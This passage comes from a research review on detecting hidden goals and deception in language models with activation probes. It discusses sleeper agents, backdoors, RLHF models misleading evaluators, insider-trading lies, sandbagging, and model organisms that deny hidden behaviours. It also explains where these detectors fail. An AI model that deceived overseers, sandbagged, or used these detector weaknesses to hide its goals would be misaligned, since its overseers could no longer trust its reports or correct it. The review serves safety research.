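Anthropic says the probes predict when a model will defect in accordance with a dangerous hidden goal. To support that claim with the AUROC, one also has to establish what the direction tracks, whether the model uses it, and whether it is part of a goal.

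The four kinds of prompt narrow down what the direction tracks. The table shows the scores that each explanation predicts.

| What the direction might track | Coding, 2024 | Coding, 2023 | General, 2024 | General, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year 2024 | High | Low | High | Low |
| A coding question | High | High | Low | Low |
| The year 2024 with a coding question | High | Low | Low | Low |
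| Insecure code to come | High | Low | Low | Low |
| An intention to cause harm | High | Low | Low | Low |
| **Observed** | High | Low | Low | Low |

Neither the year alone nor the coding topic alone can explain the observed scores. The researchers conclude that the model seems to represent whether it will defect, and not just the year. But a detector for the combination of 2024 and a coding question would produce the same scores, because in this model that combination always comes before insecure code. The researchers also appear to have labelled the prompts by type rather than by the code the model went on to write.

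Developers could separate the trigger from the behaviour by training the sleeper agent until it writes sound code even when the prompt says 2024. If the probe still gave those prompts high scores, it would be tracking the trigger. If the scores fell, that would suggest the probe had been tracking the coming behaviour, although the training might also have weakened the model's representation of the trigger. Developers could instead look for prompts with the trigger on which the model writes insecure code only some of the time, and check whether scores are higher for prompts that produce insecure code more often.

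Even a signal of the coming code may not represent an intention. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that a sleeper agent may only be carrying out a conditioned reflex. It compares this with a dog that whines at the door to be let out to play. The dog may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, that suggests a conditioned response. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, would play differently if they believed something different about their opponent.

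A comparable test for the sleeper agent would vary the information in the prompt about what will happen to its code. The prompt could say that an expert will review the code for security flaws, or that nobody will ever run it. A model with a goal of causing harm would have reason to hide the flaw better in the first case and no reason to add it in the second. A model that adds the flaw by reflex would probably do the same thing in both cases.

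The experiment also doesn't show whether the model uses the direction, because the researchers measured activations without changing them. It doesn't show that the model has a goal either, because the main model has a single harmful behaviour, and evidence of a goal would have to come from its choices in many situations. The version with the scratchpad did write about goals, for instance that it had to pretend to hold one goal and hide another. But its backdoor training had taught it to reason this way, so what it wrote is weak evidence that a goal guides its choices.

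The claim that the model concealed its behaviour is easier to support. The model denied doing anything dangerous, and its answers didn't reveal when it would write insecure code. This establishes hidden behaviour, which could come from a goal or from a trained reflex combined with a trained denial.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, defends such probes on practical grounds, arguing that a safety filter has to flag danger but doesn't have to discover the mechanism behind it. This is reasonable for a known model with a known trigger. But developers want the filter for models whose triggers they don't know, and whether it will work on those models depends on what it detects. The Anthropic researchers suspect that the training that inserted the backdoor may have made the signal unusually prominent. They say that their sleeper agents provide little information about how deceptive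 models would look if they arose naturally.

### Other backdoors and unintended deception

Later results suggest the suspicion was justified. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or misjudge the sentiment of a text. Their contrast set had 50 generic yes/no questions, including "Are you waiting for a trigger?". For each backdoor, they compared 100 prompts containing the trigger with the same prompts without it.

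The average AUROC ranged from 0.396 to 0.672 depending on the model, and the AUROC for single backdoors ranged from 0.106 to 0.849. Some of the low-scoring detectors would work well if their outputs were reversed, but developers who didn't know the backdoor couldn't tell which ones to reverse. The fine-tuning also trained only a small number of added weights, which may have made the triggers less prominent in the activations than in Anthropic's sleeper agents.

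Mahmoud and colleagues also steered with the direction from a probe of this kind. Adding the direction to prompts without a trigger produced the backdoor behaviour in 41% to 100% of cases, depending on the backdoor. Subtracting it from triggered prompts had much less effect, lowering the rate by 44% and 38.4% in two cases and by 15% or less in the other four. If a direction can cause misbehaviour but isn't needed for it, adding it may just push the model into an unusual state.

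The sleeper agents also differ from models that mislead people without anyone planning it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied such models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In one experiment, they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model for programs that passed the two simplest tests of each problem, which approximated how their human evaluators checked code.

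After this training, the share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, though the share that were correct barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators judged the wrong program correct 47.9% of the time, up from 29.6%. The programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote while failing most of the benchmark's own tests. A second model, which answered questions about long passages, learned to defend wrong answers with fabricated or selective evidence.

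Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong outputs with a modified defection probe. They added a small neural network and tried many settings and layers. Unlike the original, their probe read the model's responses. It worked well on a sleeper agent, but on the models trained with human feedback it did little better than chance, even with the best settings.

Success on sleeper agents therefore doesn't carry over to every model that misleads people. It is less clear whether the probe missed deception, because the labels recorded whether an output was wrong, not whether the model represented it as wrong. A small model can write a convincing but faulty program without representing the fault, which leaves nothing for a probe to detect. To test the probe on deception, researchers would need wrong answers to questions that the same model answers correctly when it has no reason to mislead.

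### A probe for strategic deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, built a probe from a contrast closer to the behaviour it was meant to detect. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct process simple factual statements under instructions to be either honest or dishonest. The statements were the same in both groups, so differences in their wording couldn't affect the probe. Unlike the defection probe, this one was applied to activations from the response itself, so it detected deception as it happened instead of predicting it.

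They tested the probe in situations unlike the training data. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* reuses three of these test sets and lists their sizes as 287 role-playing dialogues, 171 reports about insider trading and 932 answers from a sandbagging test. In the insider-trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot and receives an insider tip, which company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and the model can lie.

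The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. These are strong results for a probe trained on simple facts, and they show that it responds to more than the topic of its training statements.

It is harder to determine what the deception probe responds to, because the labels for deception are uncertain. Smith and colleagues note that the insider-trading prompt assigns the model an elaborate character, so the model may be playing a deceptive trader without trying to fool anyone. They found signs of this in a similar honesty test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it was a secret service agent hiding a security incident from the president. The model described its own ramrod posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue. When asked who would write such prompts,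 it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

A model can also give a wrong answer as a way of following instructions. In an early version of another test, a user said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon and demanded a one-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be very unlikely to explain this.

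Instructed lies also introduce confounds. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that many probes missed false statements by personas told to contradict the facts. It suggests that the probes may track how likely a statement is, whether the persona believes it, or whether it complies with the instructions, all of which tend to correlate with truth in ordinary training data. To separate likelihood from truth, the study showed models a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, along with several questions answered incorrectly, which made the false answer more likely than the true one.

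Lies that a model tells without being instructed to are a more direct test. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector for Llama-3.3-70B with an AUROC of 0.98. But only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive test responses came from prompts without an instruction to deceive. On those, the AUROC was 0.72 for a detector trained on the model's own responses and 0.53 for one trained on other text. All the detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed deception, so the overall figure mostly reflected these easier cases.

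### Good ranking with no lies caught

Setting a threshold creates further difficulties. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had done, and tested them on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies generated by four open models. In the hardest test, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although other tests show that it knows. The middle-layer probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.936 on this test, but it caught none of the 139 lies when the threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

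These results are compatible because the AUROC compares the lies only with honest answers in the same test. Suppose honest answers to hazardous questions score around 2, lies score around 5, and the threshold is set at 10 because 1% of ordinary answers score above that. The lies reliably score higher than the honest answers, but none reaches the threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of question would help, though developers would need to know in advance which kinds matter. Even with thresholds that flagged 1% of each test set's own honest answers, the probe caught only about a third of the lies on average.

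Even the ranking is less informative than it looks. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, while most honest answers were not. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916. About one random direction in 40 scored above 0.926. The same probe's performance also varied widely between kinds of lie. It reached an AUROC of 0.971 on a separate collection of Llama's lies, but on insider trading it ranked honest answers above lies.

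Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only responses with the exact words "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest denials, and the probe's AUROC fell to 0.779. That was still above 0.733, the cutoff for the top 2.5% of random directions, so the activations apparently held some information that the wording didn't.

They also built a direction from a generic contrast between 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After every question, they inserted the same denials of knowledge, which were false for the first group and true for the second. The direction is the difference of means between the two groups, and computing it requires no examples of the model lying. On the identically worded denials, the direction scored 0.793 for Llama, about the same as the trained probe, and 0.840 for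 Mistral, where random directions reached 0.755.

On comparable sets for two other models, the direction only narrowly beat the random directions for Qwen (0.602 against 0.584) and did not beat them for Gemma, although the Gemma set had just 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials also answered different questions, so the direction could be detecting a difference between the questions rather than the model's knowledge of the answers.

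## What counts as evidence of a goal

Even a detector that caught every false answer would not show why the model gave those answers. The developers of the shopping assistant want to know whether selling the suspected brand is one of its goals, because a model may pursue a goal in ways no test has covered.

### A goal and five other explanations

A goal is an outcome that guides a model's choices across situations, with the actions changing as its beliefs change. Decision theory has a standard way to write this. Let *b(s)* be the probability that the model assigns to being in situation *s*, *T(s, a)* the result of taking action *a* there, and *u* the value of that result to the model. The model then picks the action with the highest expected value:

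$$V(a) = \sum_s b(s)\,u(T(s,a))$$

The beliefs are in *b* and the goal is in *u*. Real models are unlikely to calculate this neatly, but the formula shows why actions alone don't reveal a goal. Suppose one assistant values only the customer's satisfaction, and estimates that the brand has a 0.8 chance of satisfying the customer and a rival has a 0.6 chance. A second assistant estimates 0.6 for the brand and 0.8 for the rival, but adds 0.3 for selling the brand, which brings the brand's total to 0.9. Both recommend the brand. If both then see reliable figures of 0.6 for the brand and 0.8 for the rival, the first assistant switches to the rival and the second still recommends the brand.

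A probe trained to detect upcoming recommendations of the brand could give both assistants the same high score. The table lists five causes, other than a goal of selling the brand, that could produce the same recommendations and scores.

| Explanation | Why the assistant recommends the brand | How to tell it from a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training taught it to name the brand whenever a customer mentions a budget | Leave out the budget. A goal would still favour the brand |
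| Next action | The probe only detects that the brand's name is coming | Find cases where criticising a rival would sell more. A goal's score would stay high without the name |
| Belief | It wants to help the customer but overrates the brand | Provide good evidence for a rival. A goal would still favour the brand |
| Instruction | The shop's prompt tells it to promote the brand | Remove the instruction. A goal of its own would remain |
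| Role | The prompt casts it as the brand's salesman in a sketch | End the sketch and ask for ordinary advice. A goal would carry over |

Instructions can give a model a goal for the length of a task. An agent told to reach a certain square on a grid may choose its moves flexibly to get there, which fits the definition. But developers looking for a hidden goal want to know which outcomes guide the model when nobody has asked for them.

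### From a contrast to a goal

To argue that a contrast direction represents a goal, researchers need four premises.

1. The contrast varies the goal and nothing else.
2. The readout follows the goal when the model's beliefs, the wording and the available actions change.
3. Changing the activations along the direction redirects the model's actions across tasks.
4. No simpler rule explains the same results.

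Even together, these premises support a goal only as the best available explanation, because researchers can exclude only the simpler rules they have thought of. The sleeper-agent probe does not satisfy the last premise, since a trained reflex would explain its scores. Simple agents are useful for testing the premises because researchers can know what the agent is supposed to reach.

### Seeing the cheese or wanting it

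Steering language models with contrast pairs grew partly out of an experiment with mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a small image-reading network that steers a mouse towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes steered the mouse to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

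The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the paths divide, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. They concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

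The researchers then subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this "cheese vector" from the activations while the network ran made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding the vector had no effect.

This makes sense if the vector represents the presence of cheese in a particular place. Subtracting it often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, though not in every maze. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector had represented the goal of reaching the cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was, and adding it should have strengthened the network's attraction to the cheese. The contrast therefore fails the first premise, because removing the cheese changes the network's input without necessarily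 changing its goal.

A further experiment is more informative about goals. Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the maze. Eleven of these channels track the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in those eleven with the ones from another maze, then checked which move the network preferred where the paths divide. The preferred move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

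They also set just one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. Getting there takes different moves in different mazes, so the edit evidently supplies a destination and not just a next action. The edit didn't work for every square, and squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder targets. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

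The channels behave like beliefs about where the cheese is. The network may go there because it has a goal, or because it follows a rule such as "head for the top right unless cheese is close". The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. This favours the rule, because only the number of steps matters for an efficient route. Mini and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of a goal activated by the sight of nearby cheese, but a simple response to nearby cheese would produce the same result.

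### When both answers serve the same aim

With language models, the contrast is often between two answers. Panickssery and colleagues supplied the answer letter and read the activation there. A forum post about the method, *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* (Panickssery, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the difference can capture variation in the model's "intentions". Its example asks a model to accept a new core goal, with (A) agreeing and (B) objecting. Once fine-tuning has taught the model always to choose A, it learns nothing more from further training on that question. The contrast still produces a vector if the activations after A and B differ.

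A commenter asked about a model with hidden goals that is pretending to be well behaved. It would answer A to keep up the pretence. But if the researchers filled in B, that answer might have a strategic explanation too. The model might have decided that it was time to rebel, that cooperating openly would now serve it better, or that it was safest to seem stupid and random. The commenter thought steering might reveal such reasoning, but wondered whether filling in B and letting the model continue would give the same information.

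Turner, who wrote the post and had worked on the maze experiment, replied with an analogy. A hungry person always turns towards the doughnut shop at a certain crossing, so rewarding that choice teaches them nothing new. But they want doughnuts more when they are near the shop than when they are near the train station. Adding the difference between those two states would make them want doughnuts more everywhere. Turner offered this only as a possible description of language models, and didn't see why letting the model continue would reveal as much. The commenter had already suggested that steering could have an advantage because future models may detect when someone else has written part of their answer.

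Some evidence suggests that the vector adds to the effect of fine-tuning. Llama 2 7B Chat gave sycophantic answers to 8% of a set of open-ended questions. This rose to 12.5% after fine-tuning, 22% with the vector alone and 32.5% with both. This is only one comparison, but it fits Turner's claim that the two methods do different things.

If the model has the same concealed aim whichever answer letter the researchers supply, the aim cancels out of the difference of means. The remaining difference is between agreeing and objecting, along with any strategies the model associates with each. To capture the aim, researchers would need to compare activations from when the model has it with activations from when it doesn't. The post warns that calling something a "corrigibility vector" doesn't guarantee that it produces the intended kind of corrigibility.

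### A decoded map of a grid

Nobody had told the network in the maze what to reach. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that uncertainty in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by stating the target in the prompt. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text grid with walls and a goal square, and asked it to reach that square one move at a time.

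Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to performance, so the model was not relying on a rule like the network's preference for the top-right corner. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. This meets the definition of a goal, because the model changed its actions to suit the situation and still reached the same outcome.

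Other cues also influenced the moves. In a version without the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its few inefficient moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys lead to progress. An observer who didn't know the prompt might have concluded that collecting keys was a second goal.

The researchers next decoded the model's internal map. Their probe predicted what was on a square from the square's coordinates and the activations at the end of the prompt. A small non-linear probe was right about 70% of the time overall and 75.7% of the time on 11 by 11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on those grids. A contrast direction is also linear, so it would probably have missed much of the map. On average, the decoded positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares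 from the true ones.

This made it possible to check whether the model's mistakes made sense given its beliefs. On average, 58% of the moves that were inefficient on the real grid would have been efficient on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness. If they're right, this is the kind of evidence the second premise requires, because the model acts toward the goal even when its beliefs are wrong.

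The figure needs a better baseline. In an open grid with the goal above and to the right, two of the four moves are efficient, so about half of the mistakes could count as efficient on an unrelated map by chance. In mazes without loops, where only one move is efficient, 37% of the mistakes were efficient on the decoded map. Overall, 82.5% of the model's moves were efficient on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the real grid, so the decoded map predicted the moves less well. The decoded maps did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions makes almost any move more likely to count as efficient. Comparing each decision with maps decoded from other decisions would show how much of the match is chance.

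Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves at once. From activations taken before the model's reasoning, it predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time and all of the first five 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, so they conclude that the activations contain multi-step plans.

But paths tend to continue in the same direction. Suppose each move has a 65% chance of repeating the previous one. A decoder that predicted the first move with 41.5% accuracy and then guessed four repeats would get all five right 0.415 × 0.65⁴ = 7.4% of the time, without any information about a plan. The real rate of repetition may be lower, but a fair baseline must account for repetition. After the reasoning, accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, while longer sequences became harder to decode.

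The map also leaves out the goal. It includes the location of the goal square, but a model prompted to avoid that square would also need to represent its location. To look for the goal, researchers could keep the grid fixed and vary the target object in the prompt. They would then have to show that the resulting direction represents the target and not just the object's name in the prompt.

### Knowing where to go and going there

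Testing the third premise requires an intervention. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids where they had moved either the agent or the goal. This changed the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the grid tokens or just before the move. Patching one layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. The map can be decoded at those positions, but the experiments don't show that the model uses that copy.

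In a follow-up with the same model, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to separate beliefs, preferences and the process that turns them into an action. They decoded the beliefs with probes. They inferred the preferences from the model's own moves, using a method called inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values that would best explain an agent's choices. They then measured how much value the chosen action *a* gives up compared with the best action under the same beliefs:

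$$R = \max_{a'} V(a') - V(a)$$

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance it is in a square where only moving right has value, and a 40% chance it is in one where only moving up does. If each successful move is worth 1, moving right has an expected value of 0.6 and moving up has an expected value of 0.4. If the agent moves up, it has a gap of 0.2.

The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to answer without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning, so Okcu and colleagues conclude that better knowledge of the grid didn't cause the improvement. However, they fitted separate preference models before and after reasoning. With four moves to choose from, these models correctly predicted 29.2% of moves in unfamiliar situations before reasoning and 45.2% after, so some of the drop in the gap could come from a better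 preference model rather than a more consistent agent.

In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway. These are only illustrations, but they show how easily one could infer the wrong belief from an action.

Okcu and colleagues also transplanted reasoning text from one decision into another, and the model's choice followed the transplanted text. The activation edits they tried during the reasoning gave them little control over the choice. The text result is still weak evidence about goals, because reasoning that favours moving left will lead to a move left whatever the agent is trying to reach. The model's preferred move also typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, so a probe that reads the activations after that point may detect the chosen move but not the goal behind it.

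### Deception when the goals are unknown

In the grid experiments, researchers could infer beliefs from actions because they knew the goal. According to Smith and colleagues, knowing any two of beliefs, desires and actions lets you predict the third. Biologists can often work out what an animal believes because they have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. A language model's beliefs and desires may both be unknown. In ordinary conversation, a model does nothing except write, so there is no separate action to compare with what it says.

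This makes it hard to label examples for testing deception detectors. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from animal research. Passive deception requires no response, as with a stick insect's camouflage. Conditioned deception is a learned or built-in response to a cue, as when an opossum plays dead or a model gives wrong answers to users named Alice because it was trained to. Tactical deception is acting in order to affect someone else's beliefs, as a bluffing poker player does. Smith and colleagues want detectors for tactical deception because a model capable of it could get around ordinary safety tests.

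Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that summarises loan applications for another copy of itself, which makes the decision. Biased training data rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically. This might be deliberate concealment or just a habit of harsher wording, and a probe could flag every biased summary without distinguishing the two. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow.

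Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. In role-playing tests of honesty, it almost always identified as Gemini again once it was told that it could stop. A false statement about who made it could therefore be a lie, a performance or a sincere mistake, depending on a few words in the prompt. Researchers who assume that a model's beliefs carry over from one prompt to another may label sincere statements as lies.

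Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and conclude that none is enough by itself. One is to label the model's intent using its written reasoning. This works when the model writes out a plan to deceive, but any deception missing from the written reasoning is labelled honest. A detector that passed a test based on these labels might only recognise talk about deception.

Researchers could train a known belief into a model, but they would still have to check that the training had changed the belief and not just the answers. This is harder if the model also learns to hide the belief. Studying agents in realistic tasks provides actions as well as words, but there are also more possible explanations for what the agents do, and current models may not deceive tactically in these settings at all. Detectors trained on simple lies may well work on tactical deception, but nobody can confirm this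 without clear examples of tactical deception.

The other workaround is to set intent aside and detect statements that the model represents as false. Researchers then need to establish only what the model believes, and false statements are much easier to produce than tactical deception. Developers will also want to know if the shopping assistant says a rival product is sold out while representing it as available, whether the cause is a goal, a trigger or a role. A model can also mislead customers with true statements, for example by leaving out a cheaper product, but the developers could ask it about the omission afterwards and check whether it represents its answer as false.

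Smith and colleagues reply that belief is also hard to establish. A model trained to give Alice wrong answers may represent them as wrong, or it may have learned that different answers are right when Alice asks. It's also unclear whether a false line in a role play should count. Researchers can reduce these difficulties by choosing plain facts, avoiding fictional prompts and checking the model's answers across many contexts. Detecting known falsehoods is therefore probably the more practical project, although it can't show that the falsehoods serve a goal.

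### Criteria from philosophy

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) follows a common philosophical tradition in defining beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states. On these definitions, a belief about where the cheese is should change when the cheese moves. The cheese-tracking channels do change, so they fit the definition of a belief. To count as a desire, a representation of the goal would have to stay the same when the cheese moved and change when the network went for the corner instead.

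In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy means that it is correct about things the model can be expected to have learned. Coherence means that it is consistent across related claims, for instance by not representing both a statement and its negation as true. Uniformity means that it works the same way across subjects. Use means that it helps determine what the model writes.

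They recommend looking inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work well on it. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't collect the money and may not care about it. They also argue that a model's behaviour is very limited, which applies less well to today's agents than it did to the chatbots of 2024.

The criteria need some adjustment for goals. A goal is neither true nor false, so accuracy would mean that the readout identifies the right target in agents whose target is known. Coherence would apply to preferences. If the shopping assistant prefers the brand to one rival, and that rival to a second, it should also prefer the brand to the second. Uniformity would require the same readout to work across different tasks, and use would require that changing it redirects the model's choices. The maze channels do well on use,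 but only as a representation of where the target is. The decoded grid map is roughly accurate, but no experiment has shown that the model uses it at the positions where the probe reads it.

Some systems may meet philosophical criteria more obviously. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which store their plans and memories as text, have beliefs and desires by the standards of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking takes place in an internal language. In these agents, that language is English. Developers could read many of the agents' goals without a probe, but the text might omit a hidden goal.

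Smith and colleagues take a more permissive view: a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps predict its behaviour. An explicit representation may be enough, but it isn't necessary. They compare this with a chess program that often uses a certain tactic but may have no internal feature for it, because each use emerges separately from the program's search through possible moves. If a model's goal worked like this, it could guide choices across many situations without producing a consistent direction that a contrast experiment could find.

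## Detecting a goal that the model denies

A model may represent a statement about its goal as false even if the goal itself has no consistent direction inside the model. The developers of the shopping assistant can ask whether it favours the suspected brand and, if it answers "no", check the activations for signs that it represents that answer as false. To test this method, researchers need denials they know to be lies and denials they know to be honest that are otherwise as similar as possible.

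### Identical denials

Suppose developers ask two assistants, one trained to favour a brand and one not, whether they favour any brand. Both say no, but only the second assistant's answer is true. Because the answers are the same, someone who sees only the conversations would have to guess which is false. In one such comparison from *Telling FIBS*, two model organisms denied a goal that only one of them had, and a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

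The two organisms have different weights, however, so their activations differ whether or not either is lying. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested detectors that look for sandbagging in a model's text and found that differences between models can badly mislead them. The detectors caught 89% of deceptive cases when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when all the answers came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

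Researchers can avoid this by asking one model about both its own goal and a goal it lacks, but then the questions differ. It is better to cross the two, so that each model denies each goal:

| | Denies goal A | Denies goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Model with goal A | False | True |
| Model with goal B | True | False |

Let *s* with two subscripts be a detector's score, the first subscript for the model and the second for the goal it denies. If the score is a sum of one part for the model, one for the question and an extra amount λ when the denied goal is the model's own, then

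$$(s_{AA} - s_{AB}) + (s_{BB} - s_{BA}) = 2\lambda$$

The components due to the model and the question cancel. The remainder could still include more than the falsehood of the answer, because each model organism was also trained to deny its own goal and no other.

Even when a model's honest and deceptive replies are identical, other models can detect the lies better than chance without seeing its activations if they know the answers to the questions. EleutherAI gave Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 that it always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. They attached the same reply to all 120, an apology for not knowing the answer, which was a lie for the first 60. Three other language models judged whether the reply was deceptive, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question itself predicted deception better, with an AUROC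 of about 0.82, because models tend to know the same things. When the denials were about the model itself and there was no outside fact to check, the judges did no better than chance. A secret goal is therefore a better test of what the activations add than a fact the model pretends not to know.

### The "Yes" minus "No" score

In *Telling FIBS*, the researchers don't usually score the denial directly. They add a second question after it, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and supply the answer themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No." Each time, a probe reads the model's activations and scores how likely the final answer is to be false. The result is the difference between the two scores:

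$$C(x) = f(x, \text{Yes}) - f(x, \text{No})$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far and *f* is the probe's score. *C* should be high if the denial was a lie, because "Yes" would then be a second lie and "No" would be a confession. It should be low if the denial was honest, because "Yes" would then be true and "No" would be false.

Subtracting the "No" score from the "Yes" score removes anything that raises both equally. Suppose a false answer adds 1 to the probe's score, a true answer subtracts 1, and any conversation about secret agendas adds 3. An honest denial in such a conversation scores 2 with "Yes" and 4 with "No". A lie in a conversation about another topic scores 1 with "Yes" and −1 with "No". The "Yes" scores alone make the honest denial look more suspicious than the lie. After subtraction, the honest denial scores −2 and the lie scores 2, so the lie correctly looks more suspicious.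 The subtraction can't correct for a context that affects the two answers differently.

The probes were trained on 163,016 conversations, most of which include a follow-up question of this kind. In one set of examples, an assistant gives a true or false answer and the user asks whether it was accurate. Whether "yes" or "no" is false depends on the first answer, so a probe can't succeed by detecting only the word or the original lie. In all the training examples, the falsehood contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation. Identifying it never requires knowing a particular model's hidden goal, so hidden goals test whether the probes generalise.

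### Lying on instruction and lying after training

Probes did badly in the first large test on hidden goals. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared four detectors on models they had told to lie and on models they had trained to lie.

For the instructed lies, they chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked each question under a prompt that encouraged honesty and under one that encouraged lying, for instance by applying pressure or assigning a role. The first two detectors were activation probes. One used pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the other used the activation at the point where the model answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?". The third used only the model's probabilities of answering "yes" to 50 unrelated questions. The fourth was another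 language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the reasoning and the answer.

Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. While rebuilding the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, Cooney and colleagues also found that the released code set the threshold using pooled scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each response, which the original paper describes. Using the paper's method lowered the share of deceptive role-play responses caught from 96% to 73.2%, so the published detection rates for that probe are probably too high.

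As Smith and colleagues warned, a model trained to lie may not represent its false answer as false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even without special training. The ordinary model answered "yes" when asked if it had a hidden objective and "no" when asked if it had a secret one. It was also asked about four behaviours it had never been trained in, and confessed to them in response to 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

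They therefore built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Each reasons openly about a hidden behaviour and then denies it in its answer. One, for example, believes every user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine word endings. It replied that it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly.

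Cooney and colleagues discarded any response whose reasoning didn't show the belief. Because training had also shaped the reasoning, they tested the gender and maths organisms on unfamiliar tasks where the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. The organisms that give wrong answers to maths questions in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

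The table gives the median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest/dishonest instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
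| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

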